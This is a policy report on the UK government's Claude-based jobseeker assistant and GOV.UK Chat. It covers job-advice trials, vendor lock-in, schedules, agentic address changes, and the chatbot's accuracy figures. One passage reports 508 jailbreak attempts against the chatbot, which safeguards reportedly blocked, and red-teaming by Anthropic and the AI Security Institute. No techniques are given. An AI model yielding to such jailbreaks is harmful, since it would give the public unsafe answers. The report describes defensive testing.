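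In the best-known trial, reported in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), Belot, Kircher and Muller invited 300 jobseekers to a computer room in Edinburgh once a week for 12 weeks to search for real vacancies. For the first three weeks everyone used an ordinary search page. The researchers then offered half of them a new page, where they could enter the occupation they wanted and see a list of related ones. Some were jobs that people in that occupation often move into, and others needed similar skills. One more click showed local vacancies in all the listed occupations.

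The group with the new page got 44% more job interviews than the group without it. Nearly all the benefit went to people who had been searching narrowly, whose interviews roughly doubled. People who already searched widely showed no clear gain. The new page cost £20,000 to design and almost nothing to run. But Belot and colleagues found no sign that more people got jobs. They had not expected to, since very few participants found work in any given week and the trial was too small to detect a difference. They also allowed that interviews in unfamiliar occupations may lead to job offers less often.

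*Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022) reports a trial by the same three economists with people who were much further from work. The 800 participants, in North West England, had been out of work for more than five years on average, and more than half had a disability. The researchers built similar suggestions into the search engine of a company that helps such people on the government's behalf, and used official records to see who found work. The share who found a job lasting at least six months and the share whose earnings reached a set threshold each rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. Because the participants' prospects were so poor, this was a relative improvement of 20% to 40%.

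But the statistical evidence for this is weak. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would still produce a difference this large up to one time in ten. Another 600 or so eligible people never searched on the site, and when the researchers include them, the results narrowly miss even that threshold. This problem is common with optional services, because advice can't help people who never open it. The people who most need the GOV.UK assistant may be among the least likely to try it.

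#### Advice for whom?

Later trials suggest that the value of advice depends heavily on who receives it. In a Dutch experiment, Belot, de Koning and colleagues messaged people who were looking for work in occupations with few vacancies per jobseeker. The messages suggested other suitable occupations and compared the prospects. *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* reports that employment, hours and income were all 5% to 6% higher after 18 months among unemployed people in markets with lasting shortages of jobs. Most people opened the message, but hardly anyone watched the motivational video included in some messages.

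*Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience* (Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari, 2025) reports a trial in Zurich that randomly divided more than 1,250 jobseekers into three groups. One group got suggestions close to their last job, another got suggestions that drew on an online test of 12 abilities, such as memory and tolerance of stress, and the third got a plain search page. Neither kind of suggestion had a statistically significant effect overall, but those based on the test helped people who had little experience in their last job and had been badly suited to it. An assistant that relied only on job history would tend to send these people back towards work that had not suited them.

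*Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a much larger recent trial, of 52,465 people registered with France Travail, the French public employment service. The researchers first used survey answers and official records to predict whether each person was too optimistic or too pessimistic about finding work. Among people who received no advice, those classed as optimists put their chance of finding a job within three months at 59% on average, and 31% found one. Those classed as pessimists put their chance at 16% on average, and 19% found one.

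The optimists sent 11% more applications to advertised vacancies after receiving suggestions of other occupations, but they were no more likely to find work. Crépon and colleagues sent some of the pessimists a message saying that searching works, that half of jobseekers spend at least ten hours a week on it, and that they could aim for better-paid jobs. These pessimists' chance of finding work within a year rose by 2.2 percentage points, from about 41%. The researchers kept this message from the optimists because they thought it might make unrealistic hopes worse.

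That finding matters for an assistant built on a language model, because such models tend to encourage whoever is talking to them. Encouragement might help a discouraged jobseeker but be wrong for an overconfident one. An assistant could ask people how they rate their chances, but it would need employment records to compare their answers with what happens to similar people. DSIT and Anthropic had not said the assistant would have any.

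#### The closest comparisons

Most of these trials tested a few lines of well-chosen advice. The French website Bob Emploi was much closer to what DSIT and Anthropic described, because it tried to reproduce the work of an employment counsellor, with personal advice, a step-by-step plan and reminders. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues followed 212,277 people for 18 months in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*. A newer version of the study, *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, reports that the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen 56.3% of participants to use the site. Users took up some of its tips and made more use of public employment services, but the researchers found no effect on any measure of employment.

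The Bob Emploi trial was very large, and its result is the most discouraging one for the jobseeker assistant. Digital coaching may still be useful, because Bob Emploi predates today's language models and the trial measured the effect of encouraging people to use the site, which some of them never did. In their 2022 paper, Belot and colleagues offered another explanation, that the site's personal advice did not link directly to vacancies, whereas theirs did. If they are right, the missing vacancy feed is one of the most important gaps in the January plan.

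*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a trial of a career coach that ran on Claude. The trial recruited 517 adults in Britain and the United States. One group set career goals in a conversation with the coach, which took about 22 minutes on average. A second group answered a written questionnaire on the same themes, and a third typed in their goals without help. Two weeks later, the 323 people who remained in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help.

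The coach was clearly better than nothing, but the difference between it and the questionnaire was small enough to be chance. People who talked to the coach did feel more accountable for their progress. This is some reason to think that an assistant that remembers last week's plan and asks about it might keep people going. But everyone in the trial already had a job, and the trial measured how people felt about their goals over a fortnight, not whether anyone was hired. It would have been useful for the pilot to compare the assistant with a GOV.UK form containing five good questions.

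A trial in Kenya may provide more evidence about the agentic part. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* describes a plan to compare advice from a person, from AI and from both together among about 4,000 jobseekers. The trial also varies whether the AI only makes a recommendation or also tries to persuade people and help them act on it, which is close to the question DSIT and Anthropic left open in January.

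#### What happens when everyone gets the advice

Even if the pilot succeeds, the government could overestimate the benefits of a national service. A warehouse worker in Leeds gains an advantage if the assistant tells them that local firms need bookkeepers, but 500 workers given the same advice would compete with each other for those jobs.

Four economists tested this in Denmark by varying the share of jobseekers in each region who received vacancy information and occupational suggestions on the public employment agency's website. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports that where fewer than half received the advice, those who did worked and earned 8.5% to 9.5% more than those who did not. In their IZA World of Labor summary, *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, the economists put the gain more cautiously,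 at over 5%. Where more than three-quarters received the advice, the gain disappeared.

A small test of the GOV.UK assistant would resemble the Danish regions where few people had advice, while a national launch might be more like the regions where many did. To check this, DSIT would have to vary how many people in each area could use the assistant and then compare the areas, as the Danish researchers did. A survey of satisfied users would not show the effect, because each of them may well have received good advice.

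### The Register's objection

Two days after the announcement, The Register's *Anthropic helps UK.gov to build chatbot for job seekers* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's plan to help the government find work for the unemployed was awkwardly timed. Earlier that week, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay predicting that AI would disrupt the job market and that the short-term transition would be "unusually painful compared to past technologies".

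Neither DSIT nor Anthropic mentioned job losses from AI when they announced the assistant, and neither seems to have addressed the point publicly since. A defender of the project could say that someone who expects a painful transition has good reason to build tools for the people going through it, and that Amodei had at least been frank about the risk. A critic could reply that Anthropic stands to gain from both the technology that displaces workers and the service that advises them.

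Amodei also predicted, in a passage quoted by The Register, that the breadth of AI's abilities would make it harder for people who lost their jobs to move to similar ones that would suit them. This matters for the assistant's design because most of the advice in the trials consisted of similar jobs. In Edinburgh, the software based its suggestions partly on workers' past job moves. If AI reduces the demand for warehouse staff and bookkeepers at the same time, those records will no longer reflect the labour market, and the worker in Leeds could take advice that looks sound and be made redundant again.

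## January 2026: how it was to be built, tested, handed over and extended

DSIT wanted Anthropic to provide staff as well as a model. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its engineers would work with civil servants and software developers at the Government Digital Service (GDS) throughout the project, so that the government could "independently maintain" the jobseeker assistant. It also described building expertise in AI and AI safety inside government as a central goal. DSIT's press release the same day did not mention engineers, GDS or maintenance.

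The arrangement dates from DSIT's call for specialists in August 2025. So does the promise of government ownership, which DSIT made in *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. In a written answer of February 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that government keeps the intellectual property in its AI pilots "to prevent vendor lock-in", the risk that changing supplier becomes too expensive. She mentioned the National AI Tender for GOV.UK in the same answer, so she very probably had the assistant in mind.

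Working side by side is a sensible way to pass on knowledge, because developers who spend months fixing a system's mistakes understand it better than those who get a manual at the end, but its success depends on who does which work. Anthropic, which was unpaid, was to take on the riskiest parts, which were probably also the ones GDS knew least about. If Anthropic's engineers wrote those parts while GDS's developers built the screens, GDS could finish the year owning code that few of its staff understood. Neither DSIT nor Anthropic said how many engineers would come, when they would leave, or how anyone would check that GDS could manage without them.

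### What "independently maintain" can cover

The Decoder reported that the government would eventually be able to "run the system on its own", a stronger claim than Anthropic made. An AI assistant consists of a model and the software around it, and a team can maintain the software without being able to build the model.

Nobody has published the design of the jobseeker assistant, but GDS has documented GOV.UK Chat in some detail. The two would probably share much of their structure.

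The outermost layer is the interface, where people type and read replies. GDS already maintains one for GOV.UK Chat. *Support GOV.UK Chat*, a GDS manual for its developers, describes the chatbot as an ordinary web application that exchanges messages with the GOV.UK app. The chatbot has its own team, separate from the one that runs the rest of GOV.UK. Government developers have built websites this way for years and would need little help from Anthropic.

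The jobseeker assistant's software sends Claude written instructions with each conversation. These might tell it to ask about qualifications before suggesting a course, or to send anyone who mentions losing their home to a human adviser. The government can own this text and edit it in minutes, but it is hard to know what an edit will do, because developers arrive at the wording by trial and error with a particular model. A line that looks redundant may be there because the model once told someone to stop claiming a benefit. Anthropic's engineers would take that knowledge with them when they left unless they had written it down or shared it.

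The next layer consists of links to other services, such as a course directory or a vacancy feed. Each link needs code and an agreement with the organisation that runs the service, and the code may stop working whenever that organisation changes its system. GOV.UK Chat has a simpler version of this layer, which finds the right guidance for a question. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each type a weight, so that current and relevant pages come up first. GDS owns that work and could still use it with a different chatbot. But GDS uses a second model, Amazon's Titan, to turn text into the numbers that the search compares. If it replaced Titan, it would have to convert all the stored pages again, because numbers from different models are not comparable.

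Tests are probably the most important layer for independence. A test might consist of an invented jobseeker's situation and a list of what a good reply must and must not contain. With a few thousand of these, GDS could edit an instruction or try another company's model and see within hours what had got worse. Without them, it would have to rely on Anthropic's judgment of its own model. techUK had told its members to expect paid contracts, including for evaluation, and buying evaluation separately would have kept the testers separate from the builders.

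According to DSIT's official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, the chatbot's software runs on GOV.UK infrastructure, hosted on computers the government rents from Amazon. Claude runs on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models, in an account that GOV.UK controls. Only people with access to that account can see the data that goes in.

The last layer is the model, which remains Anthropic's. GDS could choose among the available versions of Claude and give its chosen version instructions, but it could not alter the model itself to correct a fault or keep a version running after Anthropic withdrew it. AI companies regularly retire old models, so GDS would periodically have to move to a new version and test everything again, even if it was happy with the existing assistant.

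On a narrow reading, "independently maintain" means GDS staff could repair and improve everything except the model without Anthropic's help. That seems achievable in a year or so. Running the whole assistant without any outside company would require a model the government had trained or downloaded, which neither DSIT nor Anthropic suggested.

### Dependence on one supplier

AI News' *Anthropic selected to build government AI assistant pilot* (2026) raised concerns about lock-in on the day of the announcement and treated the transfer of knowledge to civil servants as the answer. That transfer is only a partial answer, because skilled staff can keep a system running and plan a move away from a supplier, but they cannot stop the supplier from raising its prices or changing its model.

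Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that when governments depend on private AI, policy moves from the legislature and civil service into procurement contracts, where the public has no say. Their example is a US dispute in which Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of Defense responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. The argument also has some force for career advice, though that is a much milder subject. For instance, Anthropic's training affects how readily Claude contradicts an overconfident jobseeker, and no minister or MP decides that.

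The usual reply is that the government can replace the model. GDS has already done so once, when it moved GOV.UK Chat from OpenAI's models to Claude. It chooses models on performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* says the chatbot's design allows for future model upgrades.

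This is good evidence that a switch is possible, but weaker evidence of how hard it would be for the jobseeker assistant. GDS changed models while GOV.UK Chat was still an experiment, when nobody relied on it and a bad week would have done little harm. GOV.UK Chat's model also has a simpler task, because any good model can answer from pages it is given. The model in an agentic system has to call other services in a precise format and detect when something has gone wrong. Models differ more in how they do these things, so a switch would require more adjustment and retesting.

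GDS has also tied GOV.UK Chat more closely to Claude. The product first connected to the model through a part of Bedrock that offered the same interface for several companies' models. Its developers found this awkward and often had to consult both Amazon's and Anthropic's documentation to work out how it behaved. In July 2025 they replaced it with Anthropic's own software development kit, as GDS's *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) explains. That was a reasonable engineering choice, and rewriting the connection for another supplier might take weeks rather than years. But lock-in usually comes about through a series of reasonable choices like this one, and a legal check of who owns the product would not identify them as a problem.

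In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, and the US State Department quickly moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. The chatbot kept working, but its information now stopped at May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). An older model's outdated knowledge would matter less for a jobseeker assistant that read current GOV.UK pages before each answer. But a government may have to change models for reasons unrelated to quality or price, as the State Department did, so it would be prudent for GDS to keep a second model tested and ready.

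#### Who would do the maintaining

Owning a tool is of little use without a team and a budget. In spring 2026 DSIT closed several AI tools that the government had built and owned, and could have maintained, including Redbox, which summarised documents for civil servants, and Caddy, a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports Murray's explanation that newer and widely available products had overtaken some of them. DSIT also paused its digital sourcing strategy, which was expected to set out when departments should build technology themselves and when to buy it. That guidance would have been useful for the jobseeker assistant, which combined the two approaches.

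The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 made the handover harder to follow, because it put GDS and the responsibility for public-sector AI in different departments. Dunlop calls the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, arguing that reorganisations take up time and reduce productivity, and that this work will be harder to coordinate across three departments than within one. The GDS team that was to maintain the assistant may have stayed together, but the department whose ministers and senior officials had promised to own the product no longer existed.

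By November 2026 the government was also planning a different arrangement, in which its in-house AI engineers will spend 12 months from January 2027 with the Liverpool City Region and its six councils, building tools to help people aged 16 to 24 into work and training. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) describes the tools as "publicly owned" and says trained advisers will make every decision about a young person's support. Because the engineers already work for the government, no company has to hand over its knowledge when it leaves, but the engineers will still need to obtain an AI model.

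### The schedule and how it changed

DSIT gave dates for the project on four occasions between March 2025 and January 2026.

| Document | Development and trial | National release |
|---|---|---|
| Market notice, 25 March 2025 | Pilot phase in 2025/26, with a contract from 16 May 2025 to 15 May 2026 | Scale phase in 2026/27 |
| Press release, 16 August 2025 | Prototype over six to twelve months | From late 2027, if every stage succeeds |
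| Tender, 18 August 2025 | Contract from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, extendable to 1 April 2027 | No date |
| Press release, 27 January 2026 | Pilot to begin "later this year" | No date |

The largest delay came before Anthropic was involved. In March 2025 DSIT planned to start offering an agentic GOV.UK Chat to everyone in the financial year ending in March 2027. Five months later, the earliest date for a national release was the end of 2027. DSIT did not explain the change, but its first plan allowed less than eight weeks between the market notice and the start of the contract, which was unrealistic for a competition it had not yet designed.

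The January 2026 date fits the tender reasonably well. If work began on 1 October 2025, a prototype would have been ready between April and October 2026, and a trial with the public could have followed before the end of the year. If work began only with the announcement, twelve months would have run to late January 2027, and DSIT would have needed the extension it had allowed for in the tender "should it be determined additional time is required". Neither side published the dates of Anthropic's contract.

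The tendered contract was to end by April 2027 at the latest, several months before the earliest national release. In that time, someone would have had to run the assistant, fix any problems found in the pilot and prepare for far more users. DSIT could have used GDS's own staff, extended the work with Anthropic or held a new competition. The handover had to succeed for GDS's staff to be able to do the work, and for DSIT to bargain from a strong position with Anthropic or new bidders.

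The dates are harder to interpret because DSIT used "pilot" in two ways. In August 2025 it said the tender opened the Pilot phase, which made the months of design and building part of the pilot. In January 2026 the UK government said the pilot was still to come, which makes sense only if it meant the trial with users. When Murray told MPs in March 2026 that a pilot was about to conclude, it was not obvious which sense applied.

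### What the assistant had to prove

DSIT planned to stop the project if it was not working. The March 2025 notice provided for "go/no-go gates" within and between the Scan, Pilot and Scale phases. At such a gate, officials review the evidence and decide whether to continue. DSIT named three qualities that the pilot would test: value, technical feasibility and deliverability. It did not define them, but in ordinary project language they mean that people would be better off with the assistant, that the technology can do the job, and that the government could run it as a real service.

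An assistant could pass one of these tests and fail another. If it gave excellent advice to 500 volunteers while three Anthropic engineers corrected its mistakes every evening, it would have shown value and feasibility, but GDS could not deliver it to millions of people that way. Or it might work perfectly and cost very little, but help jobseekers no more than a good web page would.

Ministers described the conditions slightly differently each time. In August 2025 Kyle's conditions were safety and reliability, and DSIT added that the technology had to be accurate enough for national use. In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd said that a decision to scale such pilots depended on "measurable user benefits" and full compliance with data protection standards. She mentioned "defined evaluation criteria", but did not list them, and break clauses, which let a customer end a contract early. The pilots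 would run in controlled environments, with security teams and data protection officers overseeing them.

The following month an MP asked what effect the pilot was expected to have on user satisfaction, call centre volumes and the accuracy of information. Murray replied that the pilot's final report would cover accuracy and value, according to Parallel Parliament. He gave no figures and did not mention call centres, although fewer calls would be one of the easier benefits to measure.

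None of these statements contains a pass mark. DSIT did not publish the pilot's size, length or location, how it would choose participants, or what it would compare the assistant with. Criteria may well exist in the tender pack or the contract, since Baroness Lloyd called them "defined". But if only the department knows the pass mark, it can easily lower it after a disappointing result, and outsiders cannot tell how demanding the test was.

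The choice of what to count matters as much as the number. If a system gets each step of a task right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a whole ten-step task right only about 82% of the time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). An evaluator could therefore report 98% or 82% for the same system, depending on whether they counted steps or finished tasks. An average also doesn't show who receives the wrong answers or how serious the errors are. An error about the date of a jobs fair wastes an afternoon, while an error about Universal Credit could leave someone unable to pay their rent.

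Judging the assistant's value is even harder, because the studies of computer-generated job advice found that more interviews did not always lead to more jobs. To know whether the assistant helped people into work, DSIT would have needed a comparison group and many months of employment records. A pilot of a few months could show whether people liked the assistant and whether its answers were correct. Those are reasonable things to learn first, but they would be weak grounds for a national release.

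### Beyond employment

In January 2026 DSIT described jobseekers as the first users of a tool for "crucial life moments", but did not name any others or say in what order they would follow. It was inconsistent about the number of products, referring to "AI assistants" in its summary and "a dedicated assistant tool" further down. PublicTechnology took this to mean a suite of tools. Anthropic described one assistant whose "initial use case" was employment.

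The most recent worked example is from August 2025, when DSIT described how a government-built agent could help someone moving home. The agent could update the address on their digital driving licence, register them with a new GP (family doctor), and register them to vote in the correct constituency.

According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), GOV.UK Chat had already helped people who were buying a home or had just become parents by answering their questions. DSIT's example is more difficult because the agent also changes three official records, each belonging to a different body with different rules. The jobseeker in Leeds might, for example, find a bookkeeping job in Sheffield and move there.

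#### The driving licence

The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) keeps the record of drivers and has to be sure that a request to change an address comes from the licence holder. People use driving licences as proof of identity, so a thief who redirected someone's licence to another address could more easily open accounts in their name. To change an address, the assistant would therefore need a much stronger identity check than career advice requires.

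The obvious candidate is GOV.UK One Login, the government's account for signing in to its services. Murray told MPs in February 2026 that 15 million people, a minority of adults, had proved their identity with it, according to Parallel Parliament. A national digital ID might eventually have covered more people, but the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped the plan in July, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*.

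The assistant would also need a connection to DVLA to send the new address and check that the change had gone through. In July 2026 GDS was only about to test letting people see their DVLA information in the GOV.UK app, according to GDS's *GOV.UK app* (2026). Showing a record is much safer than changing it, because a display error leaves the record itself correct. If the worker owns a car, its registration is a separate record with its own address, and someone who asks an assistant to "update my licence" may not realise that the registration still has the old one.

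#### The GP

Registering with a GP can involve a lighter identity check, but it requires far more sensitive information. In England a surgery does not normally need proof of identity to accept a patient, but a new patient usually answers questions about illnesses, medicines, smoking and drinking. An assistant that already knew about the worker's back injury from the career conversation could fill in that answer. However, the worker mentioned the injury to avoid jobs with heavy lifting, so the assistant would have to ask before using that information for anything else.

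The assistant could not complete this step alone either. It can apply, but GP practices are mostly independent businesses under contract to the NHS, and a practice can turn someone away if its list is full or the person lives outside its area. The worker also has to choose a practice, and the nearest one may not suit someone who needs evening appointments. Joining a new practice would end the registration in Leeds, which could interrupt a repeat prescription if nobody had planned for it.

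#### The electoral register

The main problem here is authority. Each area has an electoral registration officer who keeps the register, decides on applications and works out the constituency from the address. Applicants normally give their date of birth, nationality and National Insurance number, which the officer can check against government records. They must also declare that the details are true, and knowingly giving false ones is an offence. An assistant could prepare the whole application, but if it submitted the form without showing it to the worker, it would be making a legal declaration on the worker's behalf.

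The form lets voters keep their names off the open register, a version of the electoral register that anyone can buy, including marketing companies. This option is easy to overlook, and an agent that prioritised speed might leave the default in place. Someone who had moved to get away from a violent partner would have good reason to care about this choice, and might need to register anonymously, which is a separate procedure with its own evidence requirements.

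#### Permission to act

A login proves someone's identity but not that they asked for a particular change, so the assistant would need some record of the instruction. It could show the worker exactly what it was about to send and ask for approval before each change, or the worker could give general permission once by saying "tell everyone I've moved". General permission saves more time, but the worker might not discover a mistake in their voter registration until the next election. Approving each change is safer and still saves the worker from typing the same address three times, though it loses much of the promised convenience.

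Whichever method DSIT chose, each step could fail separately. DVLA might accept the new address on Monday, the surgery might refuse it on Wednesday, and the electoral officer might write to ask for a document a week later. The assistant would have to track all three and tell the worker which were finished. The government would also need staff to take calls when the assistant got this wrong.

Career guidance is easier on nearly all these points. A worker who doubts a suggestion about bookkeeping courses can ignore it. Bad advice can still do serious damage, as a wrong statement about benefits would, but it normally has no effect unless someone acts on it. The assistant can also give useful guidance without the worker's name or access to government records.

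#### The work behind the interface

DSIT could reuse much of what it would build for jobseekers in other life moments, including the interface, the hosting, the memory and a reliable way of asking for permission. It would still have to negotiate links to other bodies one by one, which is the slow part. Dunlop and Rowland make a similar point about the GOV.UK app in *The government needs to set out how it will achieve its vision*. They think the app could transform public services, but only if government joins up the services behind it and replaces old computer systems, and they find no adequate plan for this in the government's roadmap. They also note that a Labour government was promising "personalised services" through technology in 2005.

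GDS knew that it depended on other departments. Six weeks before the January announcement, GDS wrote in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that it was exploring whether GOV.UK Chat could carry out simple transactions, an idea it took from Ukraine's Diia.AI, and whether the chatbot could pass people to a department's support staff or AI agent. GDS was still looking for departments willing to take part.

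The existing Tell Us Once service suggests that AI is not essential for notifying several public bodies of a change of address at once. When someone dies, relatives in most of Britain can use the service to notify several public bodies together, including DVLA and the local council, which removes the person from the electoral register. Relatives need only a form and a reference number from the registrar, because the organisations agreed in advance to accept one notification. A similar agreement about changes of address would be useful with or without Claude. A language model could then help people who don't know which bodies to tell, or whose circumstances don't fit the form.

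The app also covers only England and Wales, according to GDS's *GOV.UK app*, part of the roadmap. If the bookkeeping job had been in Edinburgh, the worker would have left the area the app covers just when they needed it, and moved to a separate health service. The roadmap gives March 2027 as the date for "agentic answers" in GOV.UK Chat, meaning a more conversational chatbot that guides people to fuller answers. GDS expects the new design to let it add more agentic abilities over time, but gives no date for one that could change an address.

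## March to May 2026: GOV.UK Chat opens to the public

GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot that GDS built on Claude, opened to the public on 26 March 2026, two months after DSIT and Anthropic announced the jobseeker assistant. GDS has published the chatbot's design, its test results and some of its weaknesses, which makes it the best-documented example of how a Claude-based government tool behaves when the British public uses it.

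### How the chatbot produces an answer

The Government Digital Service (GDS) described the chatbot's design in an algorithmic transparency record, a form in which public bodies explain how they use such software. The record dates from October 2025, when GDS was testing the chatbot in the GOV.UK app, so the version it later launched may differ.

When someone asks a question, such as whether they can claim Universal Credit with £4,000 in savings, the software first checks it for text in the format of an email address, phone number or bank card number. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the person. Otherwise it saves the question and passes it to Claude, which classifies it. Someone who asks for advice, for instance, gets a suggestion about where to go instead. A separate filter blocks inappropriate questions.

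The question about savings then goes to the search. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GDS excludes document types that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. The software splits the remaining 100,000 or so pages into roughly 700,000 sections. When a department edits a page, the search index updates automatically, so a change to the savings limit can reach the chatbot without anyone retraining a model.

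Claude then drafts an answer from the sections the search found. GDS tells it to ignore what it learned in training, but models do not always follow instructions. A language model therefore checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The person sees the answer only if it passes. The answer comes with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

In the pilots this took an average of 10.7 seconds, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Testers were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies. They also liked seeing the start of an answer while the model was still writing the rest. To allow that, GDS would have to redesign some of its safety checks, presumably because those checks need the complete text. An agentic system may call the model several times before it replies, so its users could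 wait longer.

### Anthropic's part

Developers at the Government Digital Service (GDS) built the chatbot with some help from Anthropic. GDS says Anthropic provided general advice on using its products, suggestions about GDS's plans, and engineering support. GDS gives the procurement route as an "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" but does not explain the term. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in March 2026 that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had also worked on the safeguards and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

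According to DSIT's privacy notice of October 2025, Anthropic does not receive or store the questions, because GDS hosts Claude in its own account on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Amazon processes the data in the EU. If GDS hosted the jobseeker assistant the same way, Anthropic would not have jobseekers' conversations to train its models on.

### The pilots

In late 2023, the Government Digital Service (GDS) invited 1,000 people to test a prototype of GOV.UK Chat (GDS, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). Two larger pilots followed. In the first, GDS put links on selected business pages of GOV.UK and admitted people from a waiting list (GDS, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). In the second, it gave iPhone users a test version of the GOV.UK app for four weeks.

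| | First test | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Late 2023 | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| People | 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | Not published | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Model | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at the start | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Survey responses | 157 | 576 | 45 |

In the two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,500 questions. About 90% of the questions came from the website pilot, which began with OpenAI's models, and GDS has not said whether it switched to Claude before that pilot ended. So the clearest evidence about Claude comes from 641 iPhone owners who were willing to install test software, and they are unlikely to be typical of jobseekers.

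To study the website pilot, the Government Digital Service (GDS) timed 99 people on five tasks each, asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week, and had assessors score 1,084 answers by hand. Participants said the chatbot saved them time, and some said it saved them a phone call. In its transparency record, however, GDS calls the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only "comparable to using GOV.UK Search", so a jobseeker who is good at searching might gain little from it.

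In the app pilot's survey, which had 45 responses, 73% of people (about 33) found the chatbot useful and 64% (about 29) were satisfied. With so few responses, the figures for all users could easily be ten points higher or lower. In 2023, nearly 70% had found the GPT-3.5 prototype useful and just under 65% had been satisfied. GDS made the answers much more accurate between the two surveys, but people seem to have been about as satisfied as before. The comparison is rough because different people took part. Users often can't tell whether an answer is right, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy.

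### What the accuracy figure measures

The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject specialists score some answers, and automated tools score others. One of these tools is a language model that estimates how many of the facts in an answer are correct and how many of the necessary facts the answer includes. If the chatbot told the person with £4,000 in savings that they can claim, but didn't mention that a partner's savings count too, its answer would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

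GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of the question, so the 90% accuracy figure does not mean that one answer in ten was false.

But GDS did not publish how many answers the figure covers, the results for each subject or how serious the errors were. It also did not say whether the figure includes questions the chatbot failed to answer. The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions (those that government guidance covers) after GDS let it ask for clarification of ambiguous questions. If the accuracy figure covers only answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions got a fully accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79).

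GDS scored the answers against its own guidance, so an answer could match the guidance and still be wrong for someone who had not mentioned a relevant detail. GDS did not report whether people who acted on the answers got what they were entitled to.

During the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot (trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response), or about one for every 52 questions. GDS says its safeguards stopped them all, but it could only count the attempts it noticed. It accepts in its transparency record that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail.

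### Launch and use

The Government Digital Service (GDS) released the chatbot in the app on 26 March without publicity, to watch ordinary use first. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS said performance matched the recent pilot's. The most popular topics were tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Trendall reported that the app had 563,000 registered users at launch, so between 1% and 2% of them had tried the chatbot before GDS advertised it.

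In its launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), DSIT promised "instant, clear and reliable answers". It also said research suggested the chatbot could answer up to half of the questions people call government with, but did not name the research. GDS's posts in July and August contain no figures on whether calls had fallen.

Users need a GOV.UK One Login account, though they don't have to prove their identity. Computer Weekly reported that the app also requires a phone running at least iOS 16 or Android 10. That could exclude some long-term unemployed people who cannot afford to replace an old phone.

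Later usage figures are vague. In July the Government Digital Service (GDS) announced that the app had been downloaded more than 600,000 times, but said only that "thousands" of people were using the chatbot. The following month, in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), GDS still called the chatbot experimental and said its next task was to help people with little experience of AI ask a first question.

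GDS had planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot across the GOV.UK website later in 2026. Departments could already use a web version for testing, according to GDS's developer manual. The public still had to use the app in late July, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). GDS does not appear to have announced a public website version or a newer user count by December.

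### An outside test

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which campaigns for taxpayers who cannot afford professional advice, tried the chatbot on common tax questions in May and reported mixed results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot gave a good answer when asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return. But it wrongly said that no capital gains tax would arise if a person gave a house to their sister. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value.

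A third question came from someone with a £33,000 pension who asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. The chatbot said no, which is correct if the pension is their only income, but people must repay it if their total taxable income is above £35,000. The chatbot then suggested checking this and gave the right link, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed the warning.

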